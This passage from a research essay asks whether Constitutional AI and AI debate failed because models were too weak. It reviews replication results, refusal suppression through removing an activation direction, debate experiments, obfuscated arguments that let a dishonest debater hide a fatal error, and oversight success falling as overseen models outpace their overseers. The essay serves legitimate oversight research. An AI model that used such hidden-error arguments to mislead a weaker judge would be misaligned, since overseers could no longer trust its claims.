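In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) tried the whole process on Llama 3 8B, with some changes. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, a relative reduction of about 41%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of helpful conversation, fell from 6.05 to 5.46.

The finished model also sometimes ended an answer by repeatedly offering further help and wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many of the revisions in the training data contained repeated emojis. The model had apparently learned this repetition and extended it to whole sentences. This may also have lowered the MT-Bench score, since the second answer in each conversation follows on from the first, and repetition in the first could spoil it. The score for second answers fell from 5.28 to 4.28, while the score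 for first answers fell only from 6.84 to 6.63.

Zhang blames the fault on the model's size, arguing that a larger model would have been better at telling emojis from meaningful text. The paper says the original 52-billion-parameter model didn't have the problem and concludes that self-improvement is "an emergent property", like reasoning and maths ability.

A single model size can't support that conclusion. To show that size was responsible, someone would have to train a larger model on the same data, including the repeated emojis, and find that it behaved normally. To show that bad data was responsible, someone would have to retrain the 8-billion-parameter model without the emojis. Neither test was done, although the paper recommends cleaning the data in future work.

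The comparison with the 2022 model isn't a substitute for these tests, because the recipes were so different.

| | Bai and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the critiques | Trained on human feedback to be helpful | Fine-tuned on a set of instructions with answers from GPT-4 |
| Harmful requests in the first stage | 182,831, with four revisions each | About 11,000 |
| Helpful answers mixed in | Two for each of 135,296 requests | None reported |
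| Source of preference labels for harm | Anthropic's own language models | GPT-4o |
| Number of preference labels for harm | 182,831 | About 6,000 |
| Final training | Reinforcement learning with a preference model | Direct preference optimization, which trains on the pairs without a separate preference model |

Bai and colleagues found that large models trained for too long with their method could also become repetitive, adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to harmful requests. That is milder than an endless goodbye, but it suggests that too much training on a narrow set of answers can cause this kind of fault in large models too.

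The positive result is also limited because GPT-4o, a much stronger model, chose the less harmful answer in each pair, so the experiment didn't test whether Llama 3 8B could make those choices itself. The paper gives no separate attack rate for the model after the first stage, so we can't tell how much of the 29-point fall came from the small model's own revisions and how much from GPT-4o's choices.

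### Differences between models of the same size

Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tried the critique and revision steps of Constitutional AI on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The results differed widely even though the models were about the same size, which suggests that size alone doesn't decide whether the technique works.

The models already had safety training, so the researchers first suppressed their refusals of harmful requests by removing a single direction from their internal activity. They then gave each model 90 harmful requests in six categories and asked it to answer, criticise the answer and rewrite it. Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 improved the most. The DeepSeek version eliminated harmful content in several categories. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B improved much less, usually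 because their critiques failed to identify the first answer as harmful. Some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. The category results are rough because each category had only 15 requests, but the models differed in the types of mistake they made as well as in their scores.

The two Llama models are the most useful pair to compare because both have 8 billion parameters and come from the same pretrained model, so the difference between them comes from fine-tuning. The DeepSeek version, whose fine-tuning included learning from a far larger model, reduced harm more, and more consistently. Ordinary Llama 3.1 often recognised that an answer was harmful but only added warnings to it. General ability doesn't explain the difference, because the DeepSeek version scored lower on MMLU (55.7%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary Llama 3.1).

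Gemma and Qwen may have done badly because of the preparation, which suppressed refusals. This hardly affected the Llama models on tests of knowledge and morality, but Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgments fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing. Qwen almost always answered "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong. On a multiple-choice safety test, it still scored between 67.5% and 88% in every category. Qwen seems to have kept much of its knowledge of harm but had trouble using it in some formats.

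In Constitutional AI, the critiques are open-ended but the preference labels come from a multiple-choice question, so a model that writes poor critiques might still label answers well. Chacón Menke and Phan did not test this, because their experiment included no preference labels or further training.

### The compute comparison for Constitutional AI

The large model in the 2022 paper had 52 billion parameters. If it was trained on 400 billion tokens, like the 2021 series, its training took about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. A model with 8 billion parameters reaches the same total after 2.6 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 15 trillion, which took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, almost six times as many as the 52-billion-parameter model.

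Bai and colleagues say they had improved their pretrained models since their earlier work, so the figure of 400 billion tokens may be too low. But to match Llama 3 8B, Anthropic would have had to use about 2.3 trillion tokens, an exceptional amount for 2022. The comparison with Llama 3 8B is much safer than the one between Phi-3 and the 22-billion-parameter model.

Based on the token counts usually given for them, Gemma 2 9B took about 4 × 10²³ operations to train and Qwen2.5 7B about 8 × 10²³. Both figures are well above the estimate for the 52-billion-parameter model, yet both models had trouble criticising their own responses. Qwen used slightly more compute than Llama 3.1 8B and did worse. Compute above the 2022 level was therefore not enough by itself, at least for models whose refusals had just been suppressed.

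It also makes Zhang's explanation of the repetition harder to accept. Llama 3 8B had more training compute than the model that supposedly avoided the repetition, so if a lack of scale was the cause, it must have been a lack of parameters. Poor training data is a simpler explanation.

If "large" means tens of billions of parameters, Anthropic's claim that Constitutional AI "can only work on large models" now looks wrong for the critique and revision steps. If it means the compute of a leading model from 2022, these retests don't contradict the claim, because every small model they used exceeded that level. The retests also don't show whether a small model can supply its own preference labels. Someone could test that by having Llama 3 8B label the same 6,000 pairs that GPT-4o labeled, training one copy on each set of labels, and comparing both with the model from the end of the first stage.

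## Debate, where early failures had other causes

Debate is the other technique that Anthropic said needs large models. Two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. In 2022, debate failed to help judges in two reading comprehension tests. In 2023 and 2024, it helped them in similar tests. People wrote all the arguments in both 2022 tests, so a weak language model can't have caused those failures, even though the sequence resembles the familiar history of a technique that had to wait for better models.

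### The reasoning behind debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two models each give an answer and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so developers can train a model by having it argue against a copy of itself, much as they trained programs to play Go.

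The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this exchange, without having thought of passports beforehand. The debate covers one line of argument rather than every fact about both places. But if both debaters are good, each picks the argument that most weakens the other's case, so the outcome is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

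Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. With two statements, Alice wins if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Here x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply, and 1 is a verdict for Alice. To win, she needs a statement that gets this verdict whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The judge alone could solve only the problems in P, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

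For example, Alice states how many primes there are below about a billion, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of her counts for the halves is wrong too. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half to point to.

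The 2018 paper also includes a toy experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The debaters saw the whole image. Each named a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when debaters chose them. With four, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. A debate counted as a success only if the honest debater could beat all nine possible lies.

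The protocol mattered a lot even here. In those results, the liar had to name a digit in advance. When the liar could change its answer during the game, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. With the same judge, this rule accounted for about half of the gain with six pixels and more than two thirds with four. The debaters were a search algorithm that tried 10,000 continuations per move, so this form of debate needed no language model. It was also an easy form for the honest side, because neither debater could misreport a pixel.

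### Replacing the models with people

Irving and Askell wrote in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that real debates in natural language were well beyond the AI systems of the time. They proposed that people play both debaters and the judge, so that research on the human side would not have to wait for better systems.

This design is also a good way to check whether a technique failed because the models were too weak. If debate doesn't help even when capable people argue, something other than weak models must be causing the failure, unless the technique needs debaters who are better than people. If it does help, a later failure with models might be due to their weakness. People are imperfect substitutes for models, since they may argue badly or give themselves away when they lie. In an informal debate that Irving and Askell ran on computer science, a lay judge believed the liar because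 of a misunderstanding that the honest debater never noticed. They fixed this by changing the protocol to let a judge ask questions.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) was the first of the 2022 tests. It used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen experienced freelance writers wrote an argument for the right answer to each question and another for a plausible wrong one, with short quotes as evidence. Then 194 crowdworkers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotes, and others saw the arguments as well.

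For the largest group of questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotes, and 71.7% with quotes and arguments. The order was the same in the paper's two other groups. The quotes helped, but the arguments added nothing and may have done slight harm. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments might have failed to help because there was no rebuttal, since each writer argued without seeing the other side.

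They tested that idea in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Professional writers added a reply to each argument. The 16 judges, the better half of a pool of 32, had five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. Judges who saw the arguments and replies were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Judges who saw only the story and quotes were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When the researchers rewarded abstention more heavily, about 83% of the answers judges gave were right, with or without arguments.

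Poor writing doesn't obviously explain the failure, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and replies above 7 out of 10 on average. But the writers had a stronger incentive to deceive than to inform, because they earned a larger bonus when a judge accepted a wrong answer.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) then reported a positive result with people. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY again, but judges couldn't open the story and saw only the short quotes that debaters revealed. Judges could ask questions after each round and decided when to stop. The baseline was "consultancy", in which a judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

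None of these experiments used a model, so no model had improved between them. Some of the people were different, though, and competitive debaters may argue better than freelance writers. A supporter of debate could say that the 2022 debaters were too weak, which would be a claim about human skill rather than model capability.

### Which change made the difference

Michael and colleagues name three differences between their protocol and the earlier one. Their debates had no fixed length, judges could ask questions, and judges couldn't read the story. Later studies provide some evidence about each difference.

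Letting judges ask questions probably wasn't decisive. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could intervene in a debate or only read the transcript. The number of rounds doesn't look decisive either. Khan and colleagues' model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates. However, in Michael's experiment, a quarter of the mistaken judgments in human debates (only about six) came after a single round, before either debater could answer the other.

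The remaining factor is the judge's access to the story, which also determines how much the judge can improve. Judges with 90 seconds and a search function were already right about two thirds of the time. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, 91% of judges' initial estimates were within five points of 50%.

The baseline also changed, which may matter more than anything in the debaters' instructions. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotes. Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed experts help more than one unreliable expert. An unreliable expert who is lying can withhold the decisive quote, and in 52% of the mistaken consultancies the judge never extracted the key evidence. Debate could therefore easily beat a single unreliable expert and still be no better than giving the judge the quotes alone.

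Khan and colleagues ran something close to the missing comparison, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters and judge. The judge was much more accurate when debaters could only supply quotes than when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The protocol was far better than the one from 2022 and involved no people, yet adding free argument to the quotes again made the judge less accurate, so the 2022 result may never have been overturned. Khan's results suggest that the benefit of debate comes mostly from opponents who each select evidence that the judge can trust. They don't count against debate in general, because a contest of quotes is still a contest between two opposed sides, much like the contest of pixels in 2018.

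Someone could test this cheaply with people because the one-turn study released 2,944 arguments with their quotes. New judges who can't open the stories could answer the questions with the quotes alone, the arguments alone, or both. If the arguments help these judges, access to the story explains the 2022 failure.

### When models began to debate

Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 argue before human judges. The judges' accuracy was 78% in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies, so debate gave no measurable benefit. The researchers suggested that models might not yet match humans at argument and deception, but added that they themselves might not have worked hard enough on the prompt.

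GPT-4 did argue badly. It often repeated itself, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates was redundant, compared with 3% for people. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but 74% of the time when it defended the right one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

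But the comparison with GPT-4 was too small to show that debate had failed. If the two scores are independent, their difference of −2 points has a standard error of about 6.4, so a true benefit of ten points is just inside the 95% interval. Debate's benefit was 12 points larger with human debaters than with GPT-4, but that difference has a standard error of about 8. Michael and colleagues read their results as a sign that debate improves with more skilled debaters while consultancy gets worse. That may be true, but these numbers alone aren't enough to establish it.

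Khan and colleagues reported a clear success with model debaters three months later. Their debaters could read the story, and a program marked which of their quotes were genuine. Each debate had three rounds and a limit on length. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of every argument, and another copy, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive. The 21 human judges, who had passed a test phase, were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. The human test used only 47 questions, each put to many judges, so the results are weaker evidence about other questions than the 953 judgments might suggest.

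| Study | Debaters | Judge | Judge's view of the story | Baseline | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers | People | 90 seconds | 73.3% (story and quotes) | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | People | Up to 5 minutes | 74.8% (story and quotes) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People, mostly trained debaters | People | Quotes only | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
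| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Quotes only | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | People | Quotes only | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotes only | 54% (consultancy) | 76% |

The absolute scores in the table aren't comparable between studies because the questions and judges differ. Debate's gain over consultancy is more informative. With human judges, that gain was ten points in Khan, which matches the gain in Michael with human debaters and is also compatible with Michael's result for GPT-4.

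If the difference between the GPT-4 results is real, the newer model is one possible cause, but the 2024 protocol also selected the best of 16 arguments and used different prompts, a different format and different judges. A proper retest would run the 2023 version of GPT-4 under the 2024 protocol, with human judges.

### Debater, judge or the gap between them

Debate involves at least two kinds of participant, so a claim that it needs capable models has to say which participant it means. Khan and colleagues varied the debaters most thoroughly. They took four language models, made 20 debaters from them by varying how many arguments each wrote and whether it revised them, and held a tournament. They then ranked the debaters by Elo rating, a system from chess in which one side's expected share of wins is

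1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

where E₁ is its own rating and E₂ its opponent's. A lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven.

Judges were more accurate when they watched two copies of a highly rated debater than two copies of a weak one. Better debaters were more persuasive on both sides, but their advantage was larger when they defended the right answer. In consultancy, judges were less accurate with better consultants, who were especially good at defending wrong answers. A debater's language model was the best predictor of its rating, which gives some support to a claim about capability. But the four models came from different developers, so they aren't a same-recipe series, and comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

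Training can improve debaters too. The self-play study compared successive versions of debaters trained to win, and judges were more accurate with the stronger versions. In its one-turn setting, judge accuracy also rose with the skill of consultants, unlike in Khan's experiment. One-turn debates were still more useful than pairs of opposing one-turn consultancies. The two formats are identical once training is over, so the difference must come from what the models learned in training.

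The judge's ability also matters. In Khan's experiments, GPT-4-Turbo was a more accurate judge than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo at every level of debater skill. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did much worse when debates went beyond two rounds. A researcher with only that judge might have concluded that longer debates don't work. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge with no help and one that could read the story.

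More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, covering ten scientific and technological discoveries. The researchers recorded what each judge believed before the debate, so that a judge who already knew the answer would not count as a success for the method. The title suggests that some model judges lack an ability that people have. But those models also differ from people in training and in how they respond to pressure, so the comparison doesn't establish a size threshold for that ability.

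A model judge's weakness also matters less for the original debate proposal than it seems to. Irving and colleagues wanted people as judges, and experiments use models mostly because they are cheaper, so a weak model's poor judging doesn't show that people would judge poorly. Prompts and format can also make up for much of a judge's weakness, or add to it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of language models as graders of other models' answers, found that changing the debate protocol could shift accuracy by about as much as changing the judge's size.

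The gap between judge and debaters also differed between studies. In Khan's main comparison, the judge was as capable as the debaters and lacked only the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used judges that were weaker models than the debaters and added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on reading comprehension, where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results on the other tasks were mixed. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than earlier studies had found. A debater can prove what a story says by quoting it, but has no equally simple way to make up for a judge's weakness at mathematics.

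*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies the case that matters for training, where a weak judge must decide whether a stronger model's answer deserves a reward, and reports that debate helped. The paper also summarises a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other contests between an overseer and the model it oversees, including one about hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate at a given Elo gap, but success rates fell in all four contests as the overseen model grew stronger relative to its overseer.

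This result and the finding that stronger debaters help can both hold, though they seem to conflict. Khan's debaters were copies of each other, so a stronger liar always faced a stronger opponent. When only the overseen model improves, the overseer falls behind. This matters for the claim that debate needs large models, because scale can both help and hurt. Larger models may argue better, but if the judge is a person, each new generation of debaters is also further ahead of the judge.

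### Lies that neither debater can pin down

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, described a problem that better debaters may not solve. They too used people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions that are simple to state but have counterintuitive answers. They fixed several faults in the protocol, but a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both sides might know that the conclusion was false, yet the honest debater couldn't say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments" and thought they might limit what debate can achieve.

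A debater can know that a claim is false without knowing which part of it is false. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides all the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can quickly run a standard test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no one knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. If he has to point to the false range, he will usually guess wrong. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming unlimited computing power. Bob won the debate about counting primes because he always knew which half was false.

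The judge could refuse to believe any long argument that might hide an error. This would also rule out honest arguments that take 100 steps, because an outsider can't tell them from flawed ones.

More capable models would help Bob with any fixed argument, but they might not help in general, because the dishonest debater becomes more capable too. In the example, Alice can multiply two longer primes with little extra work, while the work of factoring the product grows far more. People were already capable enough to produce this failure, and there is reason to expect it to persist as models improve, which is the opposite of the usual claim that a technique failed because models were too weak.

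Michael and colleagues saw no serious problem with obfuscated arguments, but their questions were about short stories, where a debater could often settle a point with one quote. The physics debates had no text to quote from, so the two findings don't conflict. The Barnes and Christiano experiments were also small, and were meant to find the limits of debate rather than to measure how often the problem occurs.

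### What theory has answered so far

Later theory has tried to remove the assumption of unlimited computing power. In 2024 Brown-Cohen and colleagues published "doubly-efficient" debate, which, as *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) summarises it, lets a judge with limited computing power settle disputes between more capable debaters. It is "doubly" efficient because the honest debater's work is limited too. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) discusses how extensions of that model relate to obfuscated arguments. The basic protocol suits questions where the honest debater can carry out every step of the reasoning, which Bob can't do.

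*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses Bob's problem by changing his job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. If one of 100 claims is false, he can say 99% for each, which implies one false claim on average, as he believes. Alice must then show that some estimate is wrong. If she can't tell which claim is false either, she can't pick out an estimate that she would gain by attacking.

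This relies on computational indistinguishability, which means that no one with realistic computing power can tell two things apart. Alice's trick worked because the false claim looked like all the others, but in the new protocol that resemblance also protects Bob. If Alice knows which claim is false, she has information that Bob lacks, and the protocol continues with rewards in every round to make her reveal it.

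The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent, but only under assumptions about stability. Roughly, a true answer needs at least one supporting argument that survives small errors in the estimates for its parts. An answer that depends on a long proof, where any error ruins the conclusion, may not have such an argument. It is an open question how many of the problems people would want to give an advanced model meet this condition.

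The theorems and the experiments support different protocols. The proofs concern idealised debaters who follow strict rules and split claims into parts, while the successful experiments used free text, short stories and verified quotes. None of those experiments tested the prover-estimator protocol. Researchers could start with problems where they can plant a hidden error and measure how hard it is to find, then run the old and new protocols on models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. If obfuscated arguments defeat the old protocol at every size and the new one at none, the old protocol caused the failures. If the new protocol works only on the larger models, that would be the first well-supported capability threshold for debate.

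## Checking whether anyone predicted the threshold

A capability threshold for debate, or for any other technique, would be easier to believe if someone published its location before running the experiments, because a dated forecast can't be adjusted to fit the results. Once the results are in, a supporter can see which models failed and which succeeded, and put the threshold between them. That works for almost any set of results, so it's weak evidence that the threshold is real.

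Philosophers of science have argued about this difference for nearly two centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a theory accommodates a result if its author already knew the result and built the theory to fit, and predicts it if the author didn't. Predictivism is the view that a predicted result supports a theory more strongly than an accommodated one. Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens, Whewell and Peirce among its supporters.

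### Why a forecast can be stronger evidence

Maher's best-known example uses coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. A second person predicts all 100 results before the first toss, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person far more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)^99, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. Even someone who initially saw only one chance in a billion that the second person had a reliable method should now be almost certain that they do.

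Forecasts about AI are never this impressive, but the same rule applies to them:

odds after the result = odds before × P(correct forecast if the forecaster understands the threshold) / P(correct forecast if the forecaster is guessing)

Suppose someone forecasts that a technique will fail on models below a certain size and work above it. A person who understands the threshold might be right 80% of the time and a guesser 20% of the time, so a correct forecast quadruples the odds that the forecaster understood the threshold. Odds of one to four would become even.

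Suppose someone forecasts only that the technique will work someday. If a person who understands the technique would be right 95% of the time and a guesser 90% of the time, success multiplies the odds that the forecaster understood the technique by only about 1.06. The philosopher Karl Popper similarly wrote that confirmations should count only if they come from "risky predictions".

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a different reason to prefer forecasts. Results always contain some noise, and a person who builds a theory to match known results (accommodation) may match the noise too (overfitting). Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting.

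One guard is a score that penalises a theory for each number that its author can adjust. The version that Hitchcock and Sober use, due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, is

score = log P(data if the best-fitting version is true) − k

where k is the number of adjustable numbers and a higher score is better. Take a technique that failed once on a small model and succeeded once on a large one. Perhaps its success rate is the same on both models and the difference is luck. This explanation has one adjustable number, the success rate, and its best value is 50%. The two results then have a probability of 1/4, and the score is about −2.4. A threshold explanation fits perfectly, but it has three adjustable numbers: the success rate below the threshold, the success rate above it, and the location. It scores −3, so luck wins.

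With three failures on smaller models and two successes on larger ones, the luck explanation's score drops to −4.4 while the threshold explanation's score stays at −3. These scores only illustrate the trade-off, because the formula needs much more data to be reliable. A threshold is easy to overfit to one failure and one success, and most claims that a model was too weak begin with about that much evidence.

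### The view that only the fit matters

John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". Keynes argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, not the order of events, makes the theory more credible.

The philosopher Colin Howson made the argument more precise. Suppose two theories start out equally probable. The first implies that a technique begins to work between 10 and 30 billion parameters. The second implies only that the threshold is in one of eight such ranges, all equally likely. Experiments then find it between 10 and 30 billion. This result had a probability of 1 under the first theory and 1/8 under the second, so the first is now eight times as probable. The second theory's supporters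 can add the right range afterwards, but before the experiments, that more specific version was only an eighth as probable as the original. The calculation doesn't depend on when either theory was proposed.

A theory built from data can also be very well supported. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of calculating a class's average from its test scores. The result was bound to fit the scores, but it's still correct. Similarly, if researchers test a technique on eight sizes of model trained with the same recipe, get narrow error bars, and read the threshold off the graph, it hardly matters that nobody predicted it.

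Marc Lange makes the same point with a variation on Maher's coins. If the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads, we trust both people about the last toss, because anyone can see the pattern. We need the predictor's track record only when the data have no obvious pattern.

I think Mill and Keynes are right that a prediction's date doesn't in itself support a theory, but forecasts are still almost as useful. The theory's content matters most, and a date is good evidence of what that content was before anyone could adjust it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this position weak predictivism and quotes Roger White's remark that it "is not controversial". This evidence matters a lot for claims that models were too weak, because these claims usually leave the size, measure and recipe open.

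A prediction can also count when the result is already known, as long as the forecaster didn't use that result to make it. Astronomers had measured an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but many philosophers count it as evidence for his theory because he didn't use it to construct the theory. A forecaster can likewise fit a curve to one group of existing models and test it on another group whose scores weren't used in the fit. This is quicker than waiting for new models, but outsiders have to trust that the forecaster didn't look at the second group's scores beforehand.

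*State of the field*, a review of why novel prediction matters, quotes the philosopher Michael Gardner's view that lying about having predicted a result would be "akin to fabricating experimental results". Honest people can also misremember their old predictions, as the hindsight studies found. But Finnur Dellsén, whom the encyclopedia also quotes, argues that accommodated data are less likely to be manipulated than predicted data. For example, a researcher who has publicly predicted a threshold has a reason to keep improving the prompt on the large model until the technique works.

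### What a forecast has to include

To get credit, a forecast should appear before anyone knows the result and specify the technique, measure, scale and recipe (such as the prompt and fine-tuning). The recipe is the easiest to forget. Suppose someone forecasts in 2022 that a technique will work on models trained with 10²⁵ operations, and in 2025 it does, but with a new prompt and new fine-tuning. The forecast came true, but the reason might have been the new prompt or fine-tuning rather than the scale.

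A forecast of a threshold also needs two halves, success above it and failure below it, and people often publish only the first.

Finally, the forecaster should describe a result that would count against the forecast, with a deadline.

Failed forecasts have to be counted too. If ten people each make a different forecast with a 20% chance of coming true by luck, there's an 89% chance that at least one will come true. One person can also end up with a correct forecast by predicting before every generation of models that this one will be capable enough.

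Scoring a forecaster's probabilities can show whether they repeatedly expected success too early. Suppose someone gives a technique a 70% chance of working on each of four successive generations, and it works only on the fourth. The average squared error of those probabilities is (3 × 0.7² + 0.3²)/4 = 0.39. The forecaster was right about the fourth generation but did worse overall than someone who said 50% every time, whose error would be 0.25.

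### Grading forecasts about safety techniques

Supporters of debate had said for years that the method would need better models. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* described natural-language debates as well beyond the AI systems of 2019, five years before the first clear success with model debaters. But Irving and Askell didn't specify how good the models had to be or how anyone would measure success, so no result could have refuted the prediction. They proposed experiments with people in the meantime, so they weren't asking anyone to wait.

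In 2023, Anthropic claimed that Constitutional AI and debate need "large" models. For Constitutional AI, the claim came after the company had already made the technique work, so it wasn't a prediction. The claim did precede the positive debate results of 2023 and 2024, but it didn't specify how large a model debate would need.

The Constitutional AI paper has the most specific forecast, with a clear measure, a model size and a method. Bai and colleagues expected pretrained models above 52 billion parameters, reasoning before they choose, to be "competitive" with preference models trained on human feedback at judging 438 pairs of answers.

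The forecast still doesn't say what margin counts as "competitive". At 85% accuracy on 438 questions, a score has a standard error of 1.7 points, so two models 4 points apart could be statistically tied. The forecast also has no upper limit on model size. If a model with 100 billion parameters fell short, a supporter could say it would take 500 billion. About half of the questions were old ones on which models already scored well over 90%, and the researchers wrote the other 217 because the old set had become too easy. Progress on the full set therefore depends mostly on the newer, harder half. Anthropic released the questions, so anyone can run the test, but later models may have seen them in training.

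A more serious problem for the too-weak claim is that the forecast concerns only one ability Constitutional AI requires, judging answers, rather than a threshold for the whole technique. The whole technique already worked at 52 billion parameters in the same paper, where crowdworkers rated the resulting model at least as harmless as one trained with human labels for harm. If the forecast came true, it would show that judging kept improving with scale, but not that smaller models had been too weak for the method.

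OpenAI's forecast about automated alignment research, in which AI systems would do safety research themselves, became more specific without becoming testable. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI wrote that its models weren't yet capable enough to help much and that it didn't know when they would be. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it set out to build a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher and gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling systems much smarter than people.

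Only the 2023 plan has a deadline, July 2027. But it was a goal, and people set goals they expect to miss. The plan also had no measure for "roughly human-level", so if AI agents complete one well-defined safety experiment on a question people chose, readers could disagree about whether that counts as an automated researcher. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024, so anyone who wanted to excuse a missed deadline could blame the reorganisation instead of the models.

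| Forecast | Technique | Measure | Scale | Recipe | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* | Debate | None | None | None | None |
| OpenAI, 2022 | AI research assistants | None | None | None | None |
| Bai and colleagues | Judging answers only | 438 comparisons, no margin | Above 52 billion parameters | Pretrained model, chain of thought | None |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Debate | None | "Large" | None | None |
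| OpenAI, 2023 | Automated researcher | "Roughly human-level" | None | None | July 2027 |

None of these forecasts includes a result from a model below the threshold that would count against it. They show that researchers expected larger models to help, which few people doubted.

### Trends that reversed

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, provides a better test of forecasting from trends. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, which offered money for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of their task and a graph of results on GPT-3 models. The contest received 99 submissions, and 11 won prizes.

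The organisers guarded against overfitting by checking the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants couldn't test. Contract workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task, so bad answer keys didn't cause the models' failures.

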